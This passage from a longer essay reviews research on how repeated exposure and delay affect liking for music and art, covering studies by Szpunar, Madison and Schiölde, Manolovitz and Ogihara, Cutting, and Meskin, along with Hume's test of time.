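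A lack of delay may also help explain why the exposure effect seems weaker for art than for simpler images. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* (2015) describes Stang's finding that the effect was weaker for paintings than for other visual material. Stang pointed out that most of the experiments with paintings had no delay between the first and second viewing. A later meta-analysis also found a somewhat weaker effect for paintings and line drawings. If the missing delay were the whole explanation, exposure should increase liking for paintings as much as for other images after a delay. Maslow's result, with its six-day interval, is consistent with this. But paintings are also more complex than most laboratory images, and their style is more familiar from the start. Either difference could weaken the effect regardless of timing.

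### Forgetting and rehearsal during the delay

Fluency misattribution is another proposed explanation for the growth, attributing it to forgetting rather than recovery from satiation. It relies largely on experiments with images shown too briefly for people to recognise. *Exposure Is Not Enough* (2013) describes the usual method, in which experimenters show an image repeatedly for 8 milliseconds or less, hide it with another image, and then test liking and recognition against new images. In several such experiments, exposure raised liking without reliably raising recognition, but in the wider research, awareness sometimes strengthened the effect and sometimes weakened it.

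Comparing a 5-millisecond flash with a half-second view also changes more than awareness, because the second view is a hundred times as long. *Exposure Is Not Enough* held the duration equal, varied whether people were aware of the images, and found an exposure effect only when they were aware. This result makes it harder to argue that liking grows during a delay because people lose track of what they have seen.

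The results on spacing also make forgetting an unlikely explanation for the rise in ratings. In the experiments by Palumbo and colleagues, ratings rose more often for spaced items than for massed ones, and people also recognised the spaced items better in a surprise memory test. On a scale where 0 means guessing, recognition averaged 0.83 for spaced nonsense words and 0.31 for massed ones, and 1.52 for spaced faces and 0.95 for massed ones. Spacing could have improved both memory and ratings without either causing the other.

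If memory helps, what people think about between exposure and rating may matter. Kirby tested whether mental rehearsal raises liking when the number of exposures is the same. Students watched letters appear one at a time and had to keep four of them in mind to respond correctly. These four letters and four others appeared nine times each. Afterwards, 181 students chose the more attractive letter from pairs of one rehearsed and one unrehearsed letter. They preferred the rehearsed letters by 0.34 standard deviations. The result was the same whether students pressed a key for the rehearsed letters or for the others, so the key press did not cause the preference. With abstract images, which are hard to rehearse as words, the preference was larger, at 0.91 standard deviations in 45 students.

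A listener who goes a week without playing a song may still replay it mentally dozens of times. If rehearsal during the delay works like rehearsal during exposure, liking could grow without planned contact or recovery from satiation. This is plausible for a catchy tune, but there is little direct evidence for it. Kirby's students rehearsed while the letters were appearing, and keeping certain letters in mind also made those letters useful for the task, which could have raised liking by itself. Stang and colleagues varied rehearsal during the delay and found no difference between helping and hindering it, but they had perhaps 12 people in each condition.

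### Failures to find an exposure effect

Researchers produce the exposure effect less reliably than textbooks suggest. Kirby lists several published failures and suspects there are more unpublished ones. If journals have favoured positive results, Bornstein's averages are probably too high. Any difference between delayed and immediate ratings could also be distorted if researchers were quicker to abandon one type of experiment than the other.

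Two newer experiments with pictures differed on whether exposure increased liking. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* (2015), 24 people rated painted portraits at two points in the experiment, seeing each portrait for half a second. They preferred the set of easier portraits both times, but exposure did not significantly change their liking for either set. *The Contribution of Attention to the Mere Exposure Effect* (2018) used advertisements that showed a product with a model. After excluding one person who had worked out the purpose of the experiment, it found that the remaining 24 preferred images they had seen before to new ones, by 0.48 of a standard deviation.

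Because both experiments were small, we might expect one to detect the effect and the other to miss it even if the effect were equally strong in both. If the true effect were 0.48 of a standard deviation, an experiment like the one with advertisements would miss it about four times in ten with 24 people.

To show that the exposure effect changes with delay, an experimenter needs to test whether the effect itself differs between the immediate and delayed groups. Finding a significant effect in the delayed group but not in the immediate group isn't enough, because the two groups may differ only by chance. *Prior brief meditation reduces distractor inhibition during cognitive interference* (2024) made this kind of comparison for a different question. Seventy-two people, in three groups, rated neutral faces, some of which they had seen before. Seen faces scored 0.32 points higher than unseen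 ones after one form of meditation and 0.38 higher after another, but 0.03 lower in the control group. A direct test confirmed that the exposure effect differed between the groups.

The meditation result also shows that what people do around the time of exposure can determine whether there is any effect. Finding no effect in immediate ratings is therefore poor evidence that a delay is necessary, because the participants may have been paying the wrong kind of attention.

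### Minutes, days or weeks

In this research, "delay" can mean very different intervals, so the table orders the main experiments by the time between an earlier exposure and the rating.

| Experiment | Time before the rating | Result | Does it isolate delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zajonc, nonsense words | Immediate | Ratings rose with exposure | No, there was no delayed group |
| Palumbo and colleagues, words and faces | About 1 or 25 seconds | Ratings rose more often after 25 seconds | No, spacing changed too |
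| Stang and colleagues, syllables | None, or a delay filled with mental activity | Same rise in each condition | Yes, but with few people |
| Grimes and Stafford, logos | Three days | People chose the old logo about 60% of the time | No, there was no immediate group |
| Maslow, paintings | Six days | People preferred the familiar paintings | No, there was no immediate group |
| Stang, spices | Immediate and one week | Pleasantness fell, then recovered | Partly, without new tasters at each date |

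For delays within a session, the experiments support either growth or no change in the exposure effect, and the reported growth may be partly an artefact of how people repeat their own ratings. The experiments with logos and paintings show that a preference for familiar items can still be present after three to six days, but not whether it was larger or smaller on the day of exposure. The week-long comparison with spices includes ratings from both the day of exposure and a later day, but the change it found in its ten participants was the end of satiation.

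All of these experiments used delays shorter than the three weeks the Saturday listener waits before rating the song again, so they can't show whether an effect that grows in the first week would later shrink, as it did for the first invented song.

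## How long does liking gained from repeated listening last?

The closest evidence on real creative work comes from music studies, some of which cover longer periods than the experiments with shapes, words and tastes. Researchers have repeated pieces within one sitting, every day for four weeks, and at intervals over six weeks. Most asked for ratings during the listening or straight after it, which shows how liking builds up, but only a few waited long enough to find out whether it lasts.

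### Ratings during a single session

Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner (2004), in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, looked for both a rise and a fall in liking within one session. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 40 students each heard six 15-second excerpts of orchestral music, two of them twice, two 8 times and two 32 times. Half of the students had to name the lead instrument each time, which made them listen closely. The others heard the music only incidentally. It played quietly in their left ear while a recorded story played in their right, and they had to press one button whenever the narrator said "the" and another for "and". Everyone then rated the six excerpts and six new ones from 1 to 7. The session took 30 to 40 minutes.

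Among the focused listeners, liking peaked at 4.65 after 8 plays, but by 32 plays it had dropped back to about the level of the new excerpts. Among the incidental listeners, it rose at every step, including from 8 plays to 32.

The difference probably comes from how much listeners learned from each play. Szpunar and colleagues suggest, much as in the two-factor account, that boredom sets in once people have nothing left to learn about the music, and someone who has named the lead instrument in the same 15 seconds 32 times has little left to learn. Someone following a story takes in much less of each play, so learning and boredom should both build up more slowly. The two groups may have been at different points on the same curve, with 32 half-heard plays amounting to a few attentive ones. In that case, the incidental listeners would also have tired of the music eventually.

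Fluency misattribution can hardly explain the whole fall in liking among the focused listeners. On this account, they liked the excerpts less because they remembered the earlier plays and discounted the ease of processing that those plays had produced. But after eight plays, when their liking peaked, they were already almost certain that they had heard the excerpts before (6.55 on a scale from 1 to 7), so their memory had little room to improve between 8 plays and 32. Among the incidental listeners, recognition and liking rose together, which discounting does not predict either.

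Liking did not always fall after many plays. In another of the three experiments, focused listeners counted the notes in plain piano sequences, some of which they heard 64 times. Their average liking stayed between 3.72 and 3.85 throughout. Szpunar and colleagues suggest that liking may have to rise substantially before it can fall substantially, though the sequences differed from the orchestral excerpts in many other ways.

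Listeners gave all of these ratings immediately after listening. After a week's rest, the focused listeners, who had visibly tired of the excerpts played 32 times, could have come to like them more again, and the incidental listeners, who had not tired of them, could have come to like them less.

Halpern, Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Audience reactions to repeating a piece on a concert programme*, studied repetition at two concerts in London. At one, an ensemble played Edgard Varèse's percussion piece *Ionisation* twice, with another piece in between. The 26 listeners rated their enjoyment and their wish to hear the piece again, and the average of the two ratings barely changed, from 5.56 to 5.51 out of 7. At the other concert, 37 people heard two new student compositions twice each, and the same average rose from 4.12 to 4.41. One composition was repeated immediately and the other after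 several different works, but the rise did not depend on the timing. This differs from Palumbo and colleagues' results with words and faces, although the concert tested only one piece in each arrangement and could have missed a difference.

Both audiences also felt that they understood the music better after the second performance and would be more likely to recognise it the next day. When Halpern and colleagues tested recognition in a laboratory with recordings of live performances, listeners did poorly, and a second hearing did not help. The listeners' confidence was unrelated to how well they did. A listener's sense of knowing a piece better is therefore weak evidence that the second hearing will have a lasting effect.

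*The Effects of Repeated Exposure on Musical Reward* (Glassman and Russo, 2025) reports a more recent experiment in which people chose their most and least preferred genres, then heard pieces from both over five repetitions. Within the session, liking fell with repetition (coefficient −0.28), but people gave higher ratings to music they found more familiar (coefficient 0.37). The model estimates the effect of repetition with familiarity held constant, so the coefficient of −0.28 leaves out any liking that repetition adds by making a piece more familiar. If both coefficients are in rating points, and each repetition raised familiarity by three quarters of a point, the two effects would cancel out (0.75 × 0.37 ≈ 0.28). The actual change in a listener's liking could therefore be much smaller than the repetition coefficient.

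### Plays spread over days and weeks

People rarely hear the same 15 seconds of music 32 times in half an hour. In 1984, the psychologist David Hargreaves compared repetition in one session with repetition at weekly intervals. *Practical Evaluation of Repeated Recommendations in Personalized Music Discovery* (Manolovitz and Ogihara, 2020) reports that familiarity levelled off with weekly repetition, while liking stayed constant under both schedules. Szpunar and colleagues instead list Hargreaves's work among studies with suggestive evidence of satiation. Neither account mentions a rise in liking from weekly repetition.

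The weekly schedule also provides some evidence about delay, because each hearing came a week after the last. If the first hearing had produced a large gain in liking that lasted the week, ratings should have risen at the second. Constant ratings suggest that any lasting gain was small, unless something else was lowering the ratings at the same time.

Madison and Schiölde found the clearest rise in liking over several weeks. Fifteen adults aged 28 to 70 played 40 instrumental excerpts once a day at home or in the car. The excerpts were each about a minute long, in styles such as pop, rock and jazz. The experimenter visited to collect ratings at the 1st, 10th, 19th and 28th presentations, over about four weeks. Average liking rose throughout. Four participants showed a slight decline at the 19th or 28th presentation, mostly for the simpler music, but none of these declines was statistically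 significant.

This result fits the one from the incidental listeners. Madison and Schiölde's participants recorded in diaries that they mostly played the music while cooking, cleaning, reading or driving. They also heard each excerpt only once a day, so they had time to recover between plays. Either the distraction or the spacing could explain why 28 plays did not reduce liking when 32 attentive plays in one session did. Madison and Schiölde point out that earlier studies tended to find a decline when they repeated short or artificial excerpts within a session.

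Each rating after the first came about a day after the previous play, because participants did not play the CD on days when the experimenter visited. The gain must have survived a day's break, or at least have returned as soon as the music started again. But the experiment ended with the ratings at the 28th presentation, so it can't show how much of the gain remained a week or a month later. One participant fell ill and stopped listening for 26 days. That person's ratings before and after the break would have been interesting, but the published averages combine them with everyone else's.

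The participants also heard all 40 excerpts equally often, and the fourth week included no new excerpts or new listeners for comparison. The rise could therefore include drift in the ratings or a growing taste for this kind of music in general.

Some of the influence of past listening may last much longer than four weeks. At the first session, before any repetition, people gave higher ratings to excerpts that resembled music they listened to (r = 0.61). This resemblance had a larger effect on liking than the 28 presentations did. Years of hearing a style may make new pieces in it more enjoyable, though people also choose to listen to the styles they like. Such a benefit would not count towards the exposure gain for a particular song, because people who know the style would have it the first time they heard the song.

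### What remains after a delay

The most direct evidence that liking gained from hearing music fades comes from Peretz, Gaudreau and Bonnel (1998), in *Exposure Effects on Music Preference and Recognition*. Participants listened to familiar and unfamiliar melodies, and later heard them again mixed with others not played in the first phase. Half rated how much they liked each melody, and the other half tried to identify the ones they had heard earlier. Hearing an unfamiliar melody in the first phase increased liking for it. The second of three experiments varied the time between the two phases, and the gain in liking faded sooner than the ability to recognise the melodies.

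This is the opposite of the pattern in Bornstein's meta-analysis, where a delay tended to strengthen the exposure effect. The amount of exposure may explain the difference. Madison and Schiölde cite this work as a case in which a single repetition was enough to raise liking, and one earlier hearing is unlikely to make anyone tired of a tune. If there is no satiation to wear off during the delay, the gain is less likely to grow.

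Liking and recognition are hard to compare because an effect that starts small becomes hard to detect sooner. Suppose that recognition begins 1.6 standard deviations above chance, that liking for old melodies begins 0.4 standard deviations above liking for new ones, and that both differences then fall by half. Recognition, at 0.8, is still easy to detect, but the difference in liking, at 0.2, takes about 200 people to detect reliably. A smaller study could easily find that liking had faded and recognition had not, even though both had declined at the same rate. The finding that the gain in liking weakens is therefore more secure than the finding that it weakens faster than memory.

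Other results do suggest that liking and recognition depend on different kinds of memory. In Peretz and colleagues' third experiment, changing the timbre of the melodies between the two phases strongly affected recognition but had little effect on liking. In an experiment reported in *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?* (1985), people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, listened to unfamiliar melodies. Five minutes later, their preference for those melodies had increased as much as it had in people without the disorder, although they were much worse at recognising them.

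The evidence is mixed. In the brain-imaging experiment in *Listen, Learn, Like!*, people preferred the melodies they had heard most often and later recognised them better. While they rated their liking, brain regions associated with memory were more active for melodies they had heard more often, even though nobody had told them to expect a memory test. The researchers think remembering the melodies helped to increase liking, but the activity could also have accompanied the liking without causing it.

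If memory of hearing a song and the liking gained from hearing it can each persist without the other, asking people whether they remember the song will not show whether exposure is still raising their ratings. A listener may remember playing a song last month after all the added liking has faded, or may still like a song a little more because they heard it in a shop, even though they have forgotten hearing it.

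### Ratings two to four weeks apart

Manolovitz and Ogihara studied repeated exposure in conditions closer to ordinary listening. They recruited 19 Spotify users and asked each for the 30 songs in their latest Discover Weekly, a playlist of unfamiliar songs that Spotify chooses based on a person's listening history. The participants agreed not to play it beforehand. Over the next six weeks, the researchers sent the songs back in weekly playlists of ten, so that each person received ten songs once, ten songs twice and ten songs three times. After playing each playlist, participants sorted its songs into "like", "not sure yet/neutral" and "don't like".

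Among the songs that people heard more than once, 263 (about 69%) ended with the same rating they started with, 73 ended higher and 43 ended lower, so increases outnumbered decreases by 1.7 to 1. Successive presentations of a song were scheduled two to four weeks apart. Unless listeners also played the song in between, the later ratings are therefore delayed ratings, though listeners gave them while hearing the song again. These ratings show little sign that liking collapses over a few weeks, but one or two earlier hearings may not have raised it much.

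Much of the increase came from undecided listeners. Of the 116 repeated songs that began as neutral, 43 moved up to "like", 20 moved down to "don't like" and 53 stayed neutral. The other changes nearly balanced, with 30 songs rising from "don't like" and 23 falling from "like". A person who chose "not sure yet" may have needed a second hearing to make up their mind, which is different from coming to like a song because it has become familiar. The three-category scale would also have missed most changes equivalent to a point or so on a 1-to-10 scale.

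The playlists for the third and fourth weeks mixed five new songs with five old ones, so Manolovitz and Ogihara could have roughly estimated the gain from exposure by comparing ratings of the old and new songs. Instead, they compared each song's later ratings with its first, which does not allow for drift in the ratings.

### Who returns to a song a month later?

A month after the last playlist, Manolovitz and Ogihara asked people which songs they had since played of their own accord, for example by searching for them or putting them in a playlist. From the answers they calculated the *return rate*, the share of the new works a person has heard that they later revisit without being prompted. This measure is useful because going back to a song takes some effort, and because it doesn't depend on how each listener uses a rating scale.

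Eighteen of the 19 participants answered, and all but one of them had gone back to at least one song. The return rate was significantly higher for songs they had received twice than for songs they had received once (z = 2.41), but not significantly different between songs received twice and three times (z = 1.22). The difference was clearer when all the repeated songs were combined and compared with those received once (z = 3.42). The evidence is weaker than it looks from the z-values, because the tests treat several hundred songs as separate observations although they came from only 18 people, whose habits probably differed a great deal.

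There is some evidence that, after a month, people return more often to songs they have heard more than once. But the follow-up did not ask people to hear the songs again and rate them, so it did not measure whether they liked those songs more than new listeners did.

One reason for caution about the return rates is that all of the repeated songs, but none of the others, were on a playlist in one of the last two weeks.

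| Times presented | Songs per person | First heard | Last planned hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 10 | Weeks 1 to 4 | Weeks 1 to 4 |
| Twice | 10 | Weeks 1 to 4 | Week 5 or 6 |
| Three times | 10 | Week 1 or 2 | Week 5 or 6 |

The songs presented only once appeared two to five weeks before the last playlist. During the follow-up month, people may have gone back to the repeated songs more often only because they had heard them more recently. The follow-up also would not have counted someone's return to a first-week song in the third week if they had lost interest by the seventh.

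Memory for titles is another possible reason. To go back to a song deliberately, a listener usually has to remember its title or artist, unless they have saved it. At the end of the six weeks, Manolovitz and Ogihara gave people the names of the songs and artists, without the music, and asked how likely they were to revisit each one. People could not remember 105 of the 544 songs, or 19%, and they forgot fewer of the songs that had appeared more often. The weekly survey probably contributed to this, because people had to enter each song's title and artist under one of the three ratings, and did so again whenever the song was repeated.

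Repetition could raise the return rate just by making songs easier to find. Suppose that people can find 60% of the songs they received once and 90% of those they received more often, and that they go back to 30% of the songs they can find in each group. The return rate is then 0.60 × 0.30 = 18% for songs received once and 0.90 × 0.30 = 27% for the others. The second rate is 50% higher, even though repetition hasn't made anyone like a song more.

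Memory may not be the whole explanation. People forgot fewer songs after three presentations than after two, but did not return to significantly more of them. If the return rate depended only on how well people remembered the titles, it should have risen again with the third presentation, though a study of this size could have missed a small rise.

By contrast, the first rating was not significantly related to forgetting at any conventional level. People were about as likely to forget a song they had liked as one they had felt neutral about, yet they returned to the liked songs far more often (z = 5.08). Differences in memory can't easily explain this, so liking after one hearing seems to have predicted what people chose to play more than a month later.

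Repetition increased returns most clearly among songs people had liked from the start (z = 3.37 for one presentation against more than one). It made no significant difference among songs that began as neutral (z = 0.62), even though 37% of the repeated ones moved up to "like" during the six weeks. Some returns may also result from early decisions. A listener who saved a song when they first liked it could keep hearing it on their own playlist throughout the following month, and each of those plays would look like a return.

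## Do good, poor, easy and demanding works change differently with exposure?

Suppose five plays add one point to any song's rating, and the point fades at the same rate for every song. Songs played equally often would keep the same order whenever listeners rated them, so waiting would not help distinguish the better songs from the worse. A delay is more useful if exposure affects works that merit liking differently from works that don't. Most of the music studies averaged across pieces, so they can't show whether it does. Some experiments with paintings come closer, because the researchers chose works they believed differed in quality or difficulty.

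### Lesser-known Impressionist paintings

In 2003 the psychologist James Cutting studied why the public keeps admiring the same Impressionist paintings. He and an assistant estimated how often people had seen each of 132 pictures by counting its appearances in books in Cornell University's libraries. Each picture was paired with another by the same artist that was similar in subject, style and date. Asked which picture in each pair they liked better, 166 students chose the more widely reproduced one 59% of the time, although they reported recognising fewer than 3% of the pictures. Children aged six to nine, who had had few opportunities to see such paintings, chose it 51% of the time, close to chance.

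The students' choices don't show that exposure caused the preference. Publishers may reproduce the better pictures more often, and adults may prefer those pictures because they are better. The children's results count against this explanation only if children can see which picture is better, and these children seemed mainly to like bright colours.

Cutting then tried to reverse the preference. Over 21 lectures, students saw single pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. The lesser-known picture in each of 51 pairs appeared four times, for about eight seconds in total, and the better-known one appeared once. At the next class, 116 students chose between the pictures in each pair. They picked the better-known one 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs among the earlier students, who had seen no slides in lectures.

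The students made their choices between 12 and 84 days after the showings, so this shift of nine percentage points did not depend on a recent exposure. That delay is longer than in the experiments with logos, spices and Maslow's paintings, and the result weakens the assumption that a lift from exposure disappears within a week or two. It doesn't show whether the effect grew or shrank over time, because no group chose immediately after the showings. Cutting also compared two classes from different years instead of assigning students to groups at random. Each lesser-known picture appeared four times as often as its partner, so the result concerns relative exposure. The salience account implies that showing both pictures four times might have produced no shift.

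All of these paintings were by admired artists. Exposure may have increased students' liking as it would for any picture, or it may have helped them notice merits the paintings already had. Only the first explanation predicts that people will also come to like bad paintings more.

### Kinkade and Millais

In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin, Phelan and colleagues tested this prediction with 60 landscapes. Forty-eight were by the American Thomas Kinkade, whom they considered a bad painter and whose work one reviewer had called a kitsch crime against aesthetics. The other 12 were little-known works by the English Pre-Raphaelite John Everett Millais, with roughly similar subjects and colours. Fifty-seven students saw the paintings during seven weeks of classes (*University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art*, 2013). They saw some once and others four or five times,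 while a control group saw none (University of Leeds, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*). Both groups then rated all the paintings from 1 to 10.

The control group was seeing the paintings for the first time, so the experiment shows how much exposure changed the ratings for each artist. The mean ratings come from *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, a philosophical paper that criticises the study.

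| Artist | First-contact group | Exposed group | Exposure gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinkade | 5.80 | 4.92 | −0.88 |
| Millais | 5.22 | 5.67 | +0.45 (not significant) |

Meskin and colleagues think that repeated viewing let the students see what was wrong with Kinkade's paintings. Meskin compares this to drinking a badly made ale, which may seem fine at the first sip but undrinkable after a few glasses. If this is right, exposure makes people's ratings more accurate, and we should trust later ratings more.

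The fall in liking for Kinkade is reasonably clear. The contrast with Millais, which would show that the effect of exposure depends on quality, is much less clear. In the University of Leeds announcement, Matthew Kieran, a member of the team, says that people liked Millais's paintings more after exposure, but that rise could easily be chance. Meskin and colleagues also found no significant interaction between exposure and quality, which they attributed to the small sample. Within the exposed group, students rated paintings they had seen repeatedly lower than those they had seen once. This was true of both artists, although the difference for Millais was again not significant. That pattern looks more like satiation than growing appreciation of Millais.

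The students may also have tired of Kinkade's style. He painted four fifths of the pictures in the set, so even a Kinkade that a student had seen only once appeared among many similar ones. An experiment with equal numbers of paintings by each artist would have reduced this problem.

*The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* raises a more basic objection, that Meskin and colleagues assumed they already knew which paintings were bad. Students seeing the paintings for the first time disagreed, and rated the Kinkades significantly higher than the Millaises. Even after repeated exposure, the average rating for the Kinkades stayed near the middle of the scale, so students had not come to dislike them. But the initial preference for Kinkade does not refute Meskin's explanation, because people should like his paintings best at first if they are immediately pleasing and their faults take time to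 notice. The same ratings would also fit paintings that are good but quickly become tiresome, so an independent measure of quality is needed to tell which explanation is right.

In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting replies that one bad artist can't represent bad art in general. All 48 landscapes were by Kinkade, so something peculiar to him other than the quality of his work could have caused the decline. Cutting asks for at least two bad artists and two good ones from the same period, with similar results for the artists in each category. This is a fair demand. Cutting still accepts that exposure might work differently for good and bad art.

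### Using exposure to identify bad art

In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues propose repeated exposure as a rough test of quality. Seeing a work repeatedly should make people like it less if it is bad and more if it isn't. This resembles comparing immediate and delayed ratings, but it relies on further exposure instead of a break from the work.

Satiation is a serious problem for the proposal. People can tire even of a favourite chorus, and that would be an odd reason to call the song bad. Millais's landscapes didn't clearly pass the test either.

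The choice of works can also make the test appear to succeed. Meskin and colleagues considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan as bad art in later experiments, but they came to like the paintings after a while and dropped them, reasoning that exposure should have made them like bad paintings less. If researchers remove every supposedly bad work that people come to like more, the remaining works will seem to confirm that people like bad art less with exposure, whether or not this is true of bad art in general. Researchers therefore need to decide which works are good and bad before they know how exposure changes liking for them.

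A related mistake is possible even when nobody judges quality in advance. In *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, Smith (2025) showed 87 people a random half of 64 abstract paintings three times each, then asked them to rate all 64 from 1 to 5. Average liking was about 2.85 for both repeated and new paintings. Some paintings were still rated higher when repeated, and Smith chose the 20 with the largest increases for another experiment. The advantage disappeared among 82 other people, whose ratings of these paintings averaged 2.97 when repeated and 2.98 when new.

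The increases disappeared, as we would expect if most of them were due to chance. Even if repetition improved liking for none of the 64 paintings, some would seem to gain a lot in any one sample. Someone who searched a music catalogue for songs with unusually large exposure gains, and concluded that these were the ones people truly appreciate, would run into the same problem. A new group of listeners should rate the chosen songs before anyone accepts the result.

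Smith also asked 84 other people how moving they found the same 20 paintings, and told them that a painting could be moving even if it was strange or ugly. The average rating was 3.19 for new paintings and 2.96 for repeated ones. Repetition can therefore make a work less moving without changing how much people say they like it, at least within a session.

### Does lasting admiration show merit?

Philosophers have used endurance over much longer periods as evidence of quality. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume observed that Homer had pleased readers in ancient Athens and Rome and was still admired in Paris and London in his own day. A critic's authority, envy of a living writer or a passing fashion can raise or lower a work's reputation for a time, but these influences change from one age and country to another. If people still admire a work after such changes, Hume thought,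 the likely reason is that its qualities are suited to pleasing human beings. This is the idea behind the *test of time*.

The argument works only if the distorting influences end, or at least vary enough to cancel out. Cutting describes one that may do neither. Museums and publishers show a painting, people like it more because they have seen it so often, and their liking encourages museums and publishers to keep showing it. Cutting argues that this bias can help maintain a canon for a century or more.

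Constant reproduction could make a painting's lasting appeal much weaker evidence of its quality. Suppose that 80% of fine paintings and 20% of ordinary ones would still have admirers after a century if people rarely saw copies of them. Lasting appeal would then be good evidence that a painting was fine, because fine paintings would last four times as often as ordinary ones. If constant reproduction raised the figures to 90% and 60%, fine paintings would last only one and a half times as often, so lasting appeal would be weak evidence.

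Hume's followers can treat a preference that has lasted for generations as strong evidence of merit, while on Cutting's account we first need to know how much of its survival is due to exposure. Cutting still says that quality probably matters, but that nobody has shown how to measure it. Cutting lists mere exposure as one of six influences on the canon, along with early purchases by collectors, the entry of those collections into museums, publicity at the time, selection by curators and later publicity by art historians. Cutting gives exposure a larger role in keeping a work in the canon than in getting it there.

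*The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* discusses a music experiment that shows how reputations can sustain themselves while quality still has some influence. Matthew Salganik and colleagues invited more than 14,000 people to listen to songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they wanted. Some participants chose without information about anyone else. Others were in one of eight groups and could see how often their own group had downloaded each song. In those groups, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, and different songs reached the top in different groups. Yet the songs that independent listeners liked best never did very badly, and those they liked least never did extremely well. Participants were following one another's choices rather than liking songs because they were familiar, but either process could keep a song popular for reasons other than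 its merit.

The philosopher Bence Nanay has objected that Cutting's experiments show only that people come to like particular pictures, and that exposure would threaten the idea of real artistic merit only if it created a taste for whole styles. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* answers that a canon consists of particular works, so an effect on particular works is enough to raise doubts about the canon. Likewise, if five plays raise liking for one song and for nothing else, the rating of that song is still inflated. There is also some evidence of a broader effect. In an experiment Cutting cites, seeing certain Chinese characters made people like unseen characters more too, though the increase was smaller.

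A delayed rating differs from the test of time because planned contact stops during the delay. This removes the continual renewal that Cutting describes, if the person doesn't come across the work elsewhere. But a few weeks may not be long enough for the effects of past exposure to wear off. Cutting's students still showed a shift after at least 12 days, though they had seen the pictures so briefly that they can hardly have studied them.

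### Is liking that comes from exposure mistaken?

Someone who enjoys a song because they have heard it ten times really does enjoy it, but they may be wrong to conclude that it is better than songs they have heard less. That depends on why the plays increased their liking. If they gradually noticed how the bass line answers the melody and now like the song for that reason, the plays helped them get to know the song, which is no reason to distrust their liking. But if ten plays of almost any song would have increased their liking just as much, the increase is no evidence that this song is better.

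Meskin and colleagues say that exposure may help people to appreciate good work. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* is more pessimistic. It argues that people can't tell which influences have shaped their liking, so even if some works really are better than others, people can't be confident that they are responding to what makes those works better. The argument applies to fine judgments, such as whether a film is a masterpiece or merely good, but not to rough ones, such as that a trained artist's still life is better than a beginner's.

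This is a good reason not to rely on listeners' explanations of why they like a song. It is a weaker objection to experiments that use comparison works, because participants don't have to know why they like a work. But even if liking for one work rose more than for the others and stayed higher, artistic merit might not be the cause. The work might just have a catchy refrain that benefits more than most from repetition.

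### Portraits that become easier to like

The effect of exposure depends on a work's difficulty as well as its quality. Claus-Christian Carbon and Helmut Leder developed the *repeated evaluation technique* to study why people often dislike unusual designs, such as novel car interiors, at first but later come to like them. People rate how much they like each design, then judge all of the designs on many other scales, which makes them think about what they are looking at, and then rate their liking again. Liking tends to rise for unusual designs but not for conventional ones.

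*When Challenging Art Gets Liked* applies the technique to portraits by well-known painters. In the first experiment, the easy portraits included works by Leonardo, Fragonard and Manet, and the demanding ones included some by Klee, Picasso and Baselitz. A separate group had found the demanding portraits less comprehensible but more individual and stimulating. After an initial rating, half of the 48 participants judged each portrait on 20 scales. The other half looked at each portrait 20 times for 2.9 seconds each time, the average time the first half took per judgment.

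The table shows mean liking, on a scale from 1 to 7, among participants who knew relatively little about art. It also includes the experiment with half-second views and two later experiments, which used different portraits. Each row covers 11 or 12 of these participants.

| What people did between the two ratings | Easy portraits | Demanding portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Judged each portrait on 20 scales | 4.30 to 4.42 | 2.72 to 3.78 |
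| Looked at each portrait 20 times for 2.9 seconds | 4.02 to 4.22 | 3.00 to 2.90 |
| Looked at each portrait 20 times for half a second | 4.04 to 4.30 | 3.06 to 3.27 |
| Judged new portraits on 20 scales | 4.43 to 4.13 | 2.48 to 3.25 |
| Judged portraits on 20 scales, then rated others by the same artists | 4.62 to 3.60 | 3.05 to 3.28 |

Liking for the demanding portraits rose by about a point when people judged them on the scales, and by about three quarters of a point when a new group did the same with other portraits. It didn't rise among people who only looked. They had also begun with low ratings, so the increase is unlikely to be just a drift back towards the middle. They saw the portraits just as often and for about as long, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the increase either.

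Belke, Leder and Carbon, who ran the experiments, conclude that people came to like the demanding portraits by working out what they meant. That is plausible, but answering 20 questions about a picture may also have led some participants to think it deserved to be taken seriously, and so to rate it higher. A control group that answered 20 questions unrelated to the portraits' meaning would help to separate these explanations.

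People who knew more about art initially gave the demanding portraits higher ratings. In the first experiment, their liking rose from 3.68 to 4.08 when they only looked, perhaps because they thought about the portraits unprompted. Judging the portraits on the scales made no significant difference to their liking in either experiment. With 12 people in a group, this difference between experts and novices is suggestive at best.

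In the last experiment in the table, participants judged one set of portraits and then rated a different set in the same styles. Liking for the demanding portraits rose by only 0.23, which Belke and colleagues take as a sign that people had come to understand particular portraits and had not just got used to a style. But liking for the easy portraits dropped by a full point. Their lead over the demanding ones shrank from 1.57 points to 0.32, at least as much as in the experiments where people rated the same portraits again. If something about the session lowered all of the later ratings, exposure to the styles may have raised liking for the new demanding portraits by more than 0.23.

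A first rating can therefore understate how much a novice will like a demanding picture after thinking about it. The experiments show this only within a session (about 45 minutes in the first experiment), and a person who has just thought hard about a portrait may feel differently a month later. The experiments also don't show that time alone would help. Someone who hears a difficult piece once and rates it three weeks later, without having thought about it, is in much the same position as the people who only looked at the pictures.

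### Separating difficulty from quality

The experiments with landscapes and portraits don't separate the effects of quality and difficulty. All of the demanding portraits were by respected painters, so we don't know whether 20 questions would have raised liking as much for an equally puzzling portrait by a bad painter. People may find meaning in any picture if they look for it long enough. In that case, effort would raise liking for demanding work whether or not the work had merit.

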